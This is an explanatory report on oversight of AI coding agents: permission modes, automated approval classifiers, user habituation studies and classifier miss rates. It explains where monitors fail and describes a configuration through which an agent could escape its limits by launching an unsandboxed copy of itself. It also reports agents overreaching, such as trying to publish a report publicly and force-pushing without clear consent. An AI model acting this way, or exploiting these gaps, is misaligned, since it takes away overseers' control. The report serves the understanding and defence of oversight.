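# AI coding agents: autonomy, human oversight and whether benchmarks predict reliability

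## What a coding agent does and where people can intervene

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by choosing and running tools in a loop. It can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, which lets it complete a whole job, such as fixing a bug. Older coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines in the open file, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. An agent works across a whole project and can take dozens of steps between user messages. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

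Anyone who uses a coding agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. They also have to estimate beforehand how good that work will be, and the most readily available evidence is usually a benchmark score, a result from a standard test.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies its tools, instructions, context and limits, and carries out the actions that the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two fit together in OpenAI's product, and Claude Code follows essentially the same sequence:

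1. The user types an instruction. The harness adds standing instructions, a description of each available tool and details such as the current folder, then sends everything to the model as one prompt.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, meaning one action such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
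4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses again with the new result included.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. The loop then stops and the user has control again.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run given the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first requests the command that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures. It then reads the faulty file and the test file, edits the faulty file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, so it writes a one-sentence report and the loop ends. Nobody scripted the order of these steps, and if the first command had shown a missing software package instead of three failures, the second step would probably have been different.

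The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the job isn't done. The last message may be a question or a mistaken report of success. A harness can also limit the number of round trips or the amount spent, but neither limit is on by default in Anthropic's kit for developers building their own agents. In the run above, a limit of two round trips would have stopped the agent just before the edit.

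An agent can also lose instructions during a long session. Each tool call's result makes the prompt longer, and one instruction can lead to hundreds of calls. Every model has a maximum amount of text it can take in, called its context window. When a session nears that maximum, the harness replaces the older material with a summary. The summary may leave out a warning typed at the start ("leave the billing code alone"), which is why Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users to put lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md.

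### The vocabulary of software work

Much of people's control over agents comes from routines that programmers already used with each other. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits, where someone can work without changing the main version. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the project's code and check that it behaves as expected. A pull request is a change submitted for review, and merging it makes it part of the main version. Continuous integration is the practice of combining changes often and having a service automatically build the project and run its tests each time.

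### Four ways to measure autonomy

A coding agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does between human checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, depending on the model, the user and the product together. The same model has much more autonomy when it works overnight unattended than when its user approves every command.

The simplest measure is actions per instruction, the number of tool calls that follow one human message. Tool calls are easy to count from logs, but ten file reads and ten deletions give the same result.

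A second measure is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy. A faster model does the same work in less time, so it looks less autonomous by this measure even if nobody has supervised it more closely.

Neither number shows who was in charge of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A developer who lays out the approach and leaves all the code to the agent has delegated only the execution. A person or another model has to read the transcript and assign each decision to one side, so this measure involves more judgment than counting or timing.

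The remaining measure is whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. In the practitioner's guide *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) asks how cleanly a team could reverse those actions and how quickly the team would notice a mistake. Edits to files are easy to reverse, and Claude Code copies each file before changing it so that the user can restore it. Those copies cannot undo changes to a remote database, an outside service or a live website. Two agents might each run for forty minutes on a single instruction, one inside a disposable copy of the project and the other with the password to the company's live database. They could match on actions, time and decisions but differ greatly in the damage they could do.

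### Five points of human control

People can intervene at five points, the earliest of which is before the agent starts, when they can set rules for it. They can write instructions in a file like CLAUDE.md, but nothing forces the model to follow them. The harness or the operating system can enforce stricter limits through lists of forbidden commands, spending limits, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask first.

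The user can next intervene when the agent proposes a plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts it. The user can also send the proposal back or rewrite parts of it. A bad approach is easier to correct at this stage because the agent hasn't written any code yet. But the code it then writes may contain mistakes that the user could not have seen in the plan.

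When each action needs approval, the harness shows a permission prompt, and a person must approve the tool call before it runs. If the person refuses, the session continues, and the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call. The model then usually tries another approach or reports that it is stuck. Automated approval replaces the person with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks tool calls, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In Codex, a separate agent can judge requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI justifies this by saying that training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat a boundary as one more obstacle.

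A user can interrupt the agent at any time while it works. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, and the model receives it once the current calls finish. Both methods depend on someone watching, and neither undoes a command that has already run.

People can last intervene when they review the finished change, usually in a pull request. The reviewer can see the whole change at once and run it, which a person answering prompts one by one cannot do. But by then, any side effects of the agent's commands have happened.

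### One bug fix under three settings

Suppose a manager at an online shop enters a price of 19.99 but the site shows 19, because the price column in the database accepts only whole numbers. Fixing this requires a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. *Active Record Migrations*, a guide for the popular web framework Ruby on Rails, explains that Rails can reverse many migrations automatically. It can't automatically reverse a change to a column's type, so the programmer also has to write the code to undo it. Some migrations destroy data, which can then be recovered only from a backup.

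The migration should convert the column to decimal numbers and keep the existing prices. A version that instead deletes the column and creates a new decimal column with the same name would erase every price on the live shop. An ordinary test suite would not catch this mistake, because the tests create their own sample products after the migration has run.

**Every action approved.** In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely but needs permission for most other actions. The developer gets separate prompts to approve running the tests, adding the migration file, running the migration on a practice database, and repeating the tests. The second prompt is the most useful because it shows the script before the file is created. A developer who notices that the script deletes a column can refuse and explain why. The third prompt is less informative because the command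 that runs a migration can look the same whether the project's settings point to the practice database or the live one. A developer could therefore approve the command and unknowingly wipe data from the shop's live database.

**Automated approval.** The developer now sees the same steps without having to approve them, and can press Escape at any moment to interrupt. Ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so the agent can create the migration file without a check. The command that runs it goes to the classifier. Anthropic lists production migrations among the actions blocked by default, so an attempt on the live database should fail, and the developer gets a notification and can choose to allow it. A run on the practice database would probably be allowed. The bad script can therefore easily get through under this setting, because writing it is a routine edit and testing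 it on practice data does no serious damage. The classifier is meant to catch dangerous actions, and a script that will be dangerous next week, on another machine, is much harder to recognize. The agent can then open a pull request without asking, although the default rules stop it from merging one that no human has approved.

**Unattended work ending in a pull request.** The developer assigns the bug report to GitHub's agent and does something else. As Microsoft describes the process, the agent studies the repository, makes its changes and runs builds and tests in an isolated environment, and then submits a pull request. The developer gets no permission prompts along the way and can follow the commits and logs, but doesn't have to. Neither version of the migration can hurt the shop yet, as long as that environment has no access to the live database.

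The developer eventually sees the proposed change, with the migration as one file among several. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two further points where the work can wait for a person. Automated workflows, including continuous integration, do not run by default until a person allows them to, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. If the repository requires approvals, approval from the developer who requested the work does not count, so a colleague must also review it. Either the developer or the colleague can ask for changes in a comment.

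The danger returns when the pull request is merged, because some teams automatically deploy each merged change and run any new migrations. On those teams, merging the pull request in practice also gives permission to alter the live database. A reviewer who studies the code that displays prices but only skims the migration has therefore approved deleting the prices, perhaps without realizing it.

### Benchmark scores and reliability

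Finding out how often an agent writes the bad script in the first place requires testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of grading them, often automatic, and its score is typically the share of tasks the agent gets right. The common score for coding agents is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes tests it could not see while it worked.

That score is an average, and agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability, which is how dependably an agent produces correct, acceptable and harmless work across repeated runs and varied conditions. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and fails the same 20, so a team could learn which tasks not to give it. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task in every run, so a team could not safely leave any task to it. If its runs are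 independent, the chance that it succeeds on the same task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%, which is useful if the team has a dependable way to identify a successful attempt.

Averages also count all failures equally, though code that won't start wastes a few minutes and an erased price list could disrupt a shop for a week. A failure is also counted only if the tests detect it. The bad migration passes its tests, so a benchmark that relied on them alone would record a success.

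Comparing its own usage data with an outside capability test, Anthropic points out that the test put the model in an idealized setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. In a real session, the agent may stop to ask what the user meant, and the user may interrupt to correct it. The agent can therefore be more useful in practice than its score suggests if a developer catches its mistakes in time, or less useful if it often needs correcting.

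## How much the main products let an agent do

How often a person gets to correct an agent depends first on the product's default settings. GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code will stop for permission at very different points if a developer installs them on a laptop, leaves the settings unchanged, and asks them to fix a bug and open a pull request.

Copilot's command-line tool asks for permission earliest. In its manual mode, it runs requests it recognizes as read-only and asks about anything else the user hasn't already approved, according to Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026). GitHub lists changing a file and running a command among the actions that need permission, so the developer gets a prompt before the first edit.

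Codex gets further before it has to stop. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, because a sandbox confines those commands and cuts off their network access. The developer can come back to a finished and tested fix without having answered a prompt. Codex has to stop before committing the fix, because the sandbox makes the project's history read-only, and before pushing it (uploading the commit to the shared repository), because that needs the network.

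Claude Code can handle a task from writing the code to adding it to the main branch. It now starts in auto mode, where a classifier replaces routine permission prompts. By default, Anthropic lets it push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main branch, and open a pull request that matches the user's request. Auto mode blocks it from merging pull requests that no human has approved, but a direct push to the main branch has much the same effect. A team that relies on that block should also set up branch protection. These are the repository's own rules about who may change a branch, and they still apply to the agent.

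The table compares the default settings of these three products and of Copilot's cloud agent, which works on a remote machine.

| | Claude Code | Codex, local | Copilot, local | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Developer's machine | Developer's machine | Developer's machine | Temporary cloud environment |
| What it does without asking | Reads, project edits, and whatever the classifier allows | Reads, project edits, and commands inside the sandbox | Requests it recognizes as read-only | All work inside its environment |
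| Tighter settings | Accept edits, manual, plan | Read-only | Rules that deny particular tools | Branch protection, required checks |
| Looser settings | Bypass permissions | Auto-review, full access | Assisted, allow all | Firewall off, workflows without approval |
| Network | Read-only web requests; classifier judges the rest | Off for commands; web search uses stored results | Asks before opening a web address | Listed hosts only |
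| Push and merge | Pushes to any branch of the project; merges only after human approval | Asks first | Asks first | Pushes to one branch; cannot merge |
| Who approves | Classifier, then the user after repeated blocks | User | User | Human reviewer before the merge |
| Date of documentation checked | 24 November 2026 | June and September 2026 | April to October 2026 | April to August 2026 |

The products also keep different records. Claude Code stores session transcripts on the developer's machine, and in auto mode the classifier blocks the agent from writing to them. Codex can export a log that shows whether each approval or refusal came from the user or the configuration. OpenAI leaves this export off by default, so a company has to turn it on beforehand if it wants to know later who allowed a command. The cloud agent's commits and logs are on GitHub.

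Codex can ask for approval so rarely because it works in a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The ratio depends heavily on the work, since a project that constantly downloads packages will need to go outside the sandbox more often. Copilot also has a local sandbox, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 7 October. When the sandbox reached the Copilot app, GitHub (2026) noted that it is off until the user turns it on for a project.

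### Settings that change the default

Many people don't use the defaults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Saved rules can also reduce how often a mode asks for permission. In June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that let Claude Code run either any shell command or any code through a program such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. These users might describe their setup as manual approval but rarely see a prompt. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so switching to automated approval could mean more checking for these users.

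At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed a command for starting a second Codex with no sandbox or approvals. An agent using that file could have escaped every limit by launching a copy of itself.

Anthropic also restricts who can loosen the settings. A settings file inside a project can't switch on auto mode or bypass permissions mode, so downloading a stranger's repository doesn't turn on either one. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, including bypass. Administrators can also remove auto mode for a whole organization. GitHub (2026) gives them similar control over Copilot. They can forbid "allow all" and still permit automated approval, or disable both.

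### The move to automated approval

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic kept auto mode optional at first for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon, to give their administrators time to review the change.

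That delay lasted about six weeks at most. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan and provider, in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described that version on 28 September. Sessions still start in manual mode at organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Recent versions also start in manual mode when a script runs them with nobody present. In those scripted sessions, any action that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged for it in advance. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organizations' default changed.

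Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Some of that increase probably comes from fewer questions as well as fewer permission prompts. A developer who writes a vague request now has fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood it.

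OpenAI and GitHub offer automated approval but have not made it the default. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, and by the end of that month it accounted for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the text processed. Outside users still review approval requests themselves by default. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide, recommends that setting for most tasks, and first-time users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. GitHub Copilot's equivalent, assisted permissions, became generally available on 26 October. Users must select it unless an administrator has made it the default for new sessions.

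OpenAI has removed Codex options at both ends of the autonomy scale. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about the command-line version, reports that OpenAI has retired the "untrusted" policy, under which the agent asked before every operation except reads known to be safe. It has also removed "full-auto", a shortcut that many scripts had used to run the agent inside the sandbox without prompts. Users can still run the agent this way through separate settings.

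The three versions of automated approval send different actions to a model and handle refusals differently:

- In Claude Code, the classifier judges most shell commands and network operations. When it blocks one, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the permission prompts.
- In Codex, the reviewing agent sees only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as access to a blocked website or OpenAI's *Auto-review* example of an edit outside the permitted folders. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.
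- In Copilot, a language model lets through requests that it considers clearly safe and sends all the others to the user.

In Copilot, the user therefore still decides whether a doubtful command runs. Claude Code notifies the user when it blocks a command, and the Codex app lists each refusal, but in both products the agent may then try another approach without asking the user.

### Working on the developer's machine

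An agent running on the developer's own machine can use the developer's unfinished edits, installed programs and logged-in accounts. It can reproduce a bug that only appears on that machine, and the developer can correct the agent during a run. The same access makes its mistakes more serious. GitHub warns that when the user turns on an automatic approval option such as "allow all tools", Copilot has the same access to files as the user and can run any shell command the user can.

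This design lets one developer write the request, answer the prompts, judge the result and push it without involving anyone else, unless the team requires a pull request. Automated approval removes most of the prompts. The developer can restore one check by starting in plan mode, but in Claude Code, one option for accepting a plan also switches the session to auto mode. That one approval can then cover the plan and every later action that the classifier allows.

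### Returning a pull request from the cloud

A cloud agent starts from a written task, often an issue (a bug report or request filed in the project's tracker). Bertram (2026), in *Copilot Agent Mode vs. Cloud Agent*, contrasts this with working in the editor, where the developer stays involved and approves commands as they run. The cloud agent works outside the editor and returns a branch and a pull request.

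Because nobody watches the agent as it works, the provider limits what it can reach. GitHub lets its cloud agent push to a single branch, either a new branch or that of the pull request where someone requested its help. The agent can't run Git commands directly, and it can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A firewall restricts its connections to a list of permitted hosts, and GitHub destroys the environment when the session ends. An organization can turn the firewall off, but GitHub warns that the agent could then connect to any host and leak code.

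A Codex cloud session has two phases. The setup phase has network access and any passwords the user has configured, to install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This protects the passwords well, but the agent can't test a fix against a live service that requires one.

The developer gives up the chance to stop a bad command or approach before the agent has spent an hour on it. Nearly all the human checking moves to the end, when a reviewer has to understand a change without having watched it develop. In repositories that require approvals, each task also takes a colleague's time, because GitHub doesn't count the requester's own approval. Bertram advises making sure the team can review one more pull request before giving an agent a backlog of issues.

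Administrators can weaken that final check too. They can let automated workflows run on the agent's pull requests without waiting for a person, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, administrators can also authorize Copilot's automatic reviewer to approve pull requests. The feature is still a public preview and is off by default. Where it is turned on, an approval no longer means that a person has read the change.

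### Running a team of agents

A developer can also run several agents at once by opening several sessions or letting one agent delegate parts of a job to others, called subagents. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks on them when needed. The engineer also left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting. The vendor hand-picked the customers in this account, so it shows how people can use the product but not how well it usually works.

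Several agents can finish work that divides into independent parts sooner than one agent can, or investigate several possible causes of a bug at once. But Osmani warns of "false parallelism", where agents working on overlapping parts of a project produce conflicting changes and make the same decisions twice. The usual precaution is to give each agent a separate working copy of the project and clear ownership of particular files. Somebody still has to divide the work sensibly, and separate copies don't help if two agents make incompatible assumptions about the same database.

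Approving individual actions quickly becomes impractical when a developer runs several agents at once. If 7.2% of actions needed permission, as in OpenAI's sample, four agents taking 200 actions an hour each would produce about 58 prompts an hour. The developer would have to switch between four unfamiliar situations to answer them. Parallel work therefore encourages automated approval, or sandboxes broad enough that agents seldom need to leave them.

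Delegation between agents can also hide instructions from the user, who may have approved the overall goal but never read the task that the main agent wrote for its subagent. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks that task before the subagent starts, applies the usual rules to the subagent's actions, and reviews its work at the end. If the classifier finds a problem in that final review, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, with a warning attached. By default, the classifier also blocks an agent from launching another that would run without human approval or a sandbox.

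In the most ambitious version, a manager agent takes issues from a queue, assigns them to other agents, checks their work and retries failures. People set the goals and policies and step in only for exceptions. Osmani recommends that separate agents write, test and review the code. That may catch more mistakes than having an agent review its own code, but it adds no human check, and people will only hear about problems the system flags as exceptions.

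### What "levels of autonomy" clarify

Several writers have tried to rank these arrangements. The programmer Steve Yegge's well-known ladder runs from using no AI at all to building one's own system for coordinating agents. Osmani thinks a single ladder mixes up how far one agent may go by itself with how many agents a person can coordinate, and draws these as two separate axes. Osmani nevertheless stacks the results into six levels:

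- Level 0: the agent suggests and the person decides.
- Level 1: the agent acts but asks before anything consequential.
- Level 2: the agent takes on a bounded task while the person stays nearby.
- Level 3: the agent works towards a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition.
- Level 4: several agents work in parallel.
- Level 5: a manager agent runs the others and people handle exceptions.

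The levels show what kind of checking has to take over as people supervise the agent less. At level 1, people may approve prompts without reading them. At level 2, the developer relies on evidence such as passing tests, and level 3 works only if a program can measure whether the agent has reached its goal. Before moving up a level, a team can ask whether it has the evidence that level requires.

But the levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of human control. Four agents that each ask before every command are at level 4 because they work in parallel, even though their user approves as much as a user at level 1 does. One agent left alone all night with the password to a live database might be only at level 3.

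A single product can also cover most of the scale. In *The Codex CLI Delegation Spectrum*, Vaughan uses configuration alone to set Codex to five levels, from "supervised" to "unattended". The choice of level depends on how familiar the code is, how well tests cover it and how long the task will take. At the "trusted" level, for example, Codex works without prompts, but the harness runs the project's tests after each turn and stops the agent if they fail.

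The order of the middle levels in Vaughan's scheme is a problem. Vaughan says that at the "guided" level, Codex edits freely and asks before running shell commands. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the setting Vaughan chose lets Codex run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and Codex asks only to go beyond it. The "trusted" level above it has the same sandbox but doesn't let Codex ask at all. Codex is interrupted less at that level but can also do less, because nobody can grant it an exception.

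The same contrast is sharper in Claude Code, where "don't ask" mode refuses every action that would have needed a prompt and "bypass permissions" mode allows nearly all of them. Neither mode interrupts the user, so someone who counted only prompts would rate them the same. Copilot's autopilot mode, which lets the agent continue by itself, can also run with either full or limited permissions. According to GitHub, the agent refuses any request that needs approval when its permissions are limited.

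A level number is therefore a poor substitute for a description of the setup. Osmani suggests writing down, before each run, the goal, the permitted tools, the evidence required, the budget, when the agent should stop and whom it should ask if it gets stuck. Two teams that both claim to work at level 3 could differ widely on these points.

The right setup can also change several times a day. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but switches to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro similarly switches to reading each review before it goes out when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests.

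## Approving each action, by hand or by classifier

The engineer at Gusto who checks each tool call by hand near live infrastructure has to read each command closely enough to notice a dangerous one before it runs. Many developers seem to stop reading closely once prompts become frequent, and in Anthropic's main test a classifier caught far more plainly dangerous commands than people did. Classifiers do much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may access or change.

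### Prompts and saved rules

At a permission prompt, the developer sees the proposed command or edit and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind. Codex users, for example, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Claude Code users can also write rules in advance. An allow rule lets matching tool calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. An allow rule for the exact command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, removes only a repetitive and unnecessary prompt, but the broad Python rules that many users have saved remove the prompt from almost anything the agent might do. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

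A saved rule may not reflect a considered decision. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle approval requests. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who has approved the same request many times may be tired of being asked.

### Why approval becomes a habit

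One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People also pay less attention to a message each time they see it, an effect called habituation. In an experiment described in the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. *When information security depends on font size* explains that people can habituate even to an unfamiliar warning if it looks like earlier notifications. This is a serious problem for coding agents, because the approval request for a dangerous command looks like the requests for dozens of harmless ones.

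An earlier Anthropic report found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's figures from August 2026 put the rate at 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Others avoid the prompts entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since an attentive person would also approve nearly everything. Anthropic's classifier, which doesn't tire, allowed 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions in a test. The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests, which shows that they do push back when they have a readable proposal. But a developer can reject a plan just because another approach seems better, and Claude Code labels the option to reject one "No, keep planning". People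 would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

Surveys give more direct evidence. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving them by default. A third had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets.

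Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully also check an agent's actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). Neither survey used a representative sample, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

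In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. An experiment by Anthropic tested whether people notice such a request in the middle of other work.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

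The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw one such prompt, so this compares different people, but habituation would produce such a decline. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

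Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The rest of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A team could use both checks and stop any command that either one rejects. In this experiment, that would have stopped 943 commands and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the team would have had to answer every prompt to get that gain.

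The testers were also least useful on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that it blocked. Perhaps commands that get past the classifier also tend to look less alarming to a person.

Anthropic paid for the experiment and sells the product that came out ahead, which is a reason for caution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has long written about the security of coding agents, accepted its main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behavior, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

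The testers weren't protecting their own code either. They would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and they may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't involve a real disaster. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Developers working on their own company's systems might well catch more than 13.6%, though the experiment can't show how much more.

The biggest limitation is that the human score comes from people answering prompts in bulk, which is a different job from stopping to study one important command. If a developer studying commands that carefully caught half of the 116 that the classifier missed, the two checks together would stop 94.5%.

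People do better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They were also selective, with only 7 allowing the assistant to announce publicly that the user was traveling but 30 allowing an unrequested call to the airport.

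Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, and people spent less than two and a half minutes on average answering them, so they had little time to form a habit. The actions were also much milder than a destructive shell command, and nobody was trying to write code at the same time, so the 59.6% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Still, it suggests that people can usefully approve actions when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

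Yan also tested whether writing rules in advance would help. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. In those prompts, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. Overall, this group blocked less than the people who had no rules and answered every prompt.

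### What the classifier judges

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness applies the user's own rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, which judges nearly everything else, including changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. It does not get the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that it leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results also made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without them, though, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If a user says "cancel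 my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job that was.

Anthropic describes the decision as having two stages. A quick first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model re-examines the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one runs only occasionally.

The classifier is supposed to judge actions by what the user authorized, which is narrower than what would help with the task. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them from the shared server. According to Anthropic, the actions blocked by default include mass deletion of cloud storage, discarding uncommitted work and force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A user can clear many of these blocks in conversation but has to be specific. For example,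 a message allowing a force-push must name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action.

Restrictions work the same way. If the user types "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even though the default rules allow them. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so the classifier can lose it when the harness summarizes a long session. A deny rule is safer for anything that must never happen.

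After a block, the agent usually tries another approach, but the user can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If repeated blocks have brought back the permission prompts, auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a decision.

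In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

OpenAI warns that Codex's automated reviewer can also make mistakes and is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. In tests for Anthropic's earlier report, the complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' normal work and allowed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overreached.

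The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, enough to make the product very annoying, but would have missed only 6.6% of overreaching ones. The slower check removes most of those false alarms but also lets through some overreaching calls that the quick check caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

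The classifier's lower miss rate in the later tester experiment, 11% compared with 17%, does not prove that it improved, because the two tests used different samples. Anthropic collected the 52 cases behind the 17% figure from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They are real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help, often after the user had said something that sounded like permission. The tester experiment used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone would also allow a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

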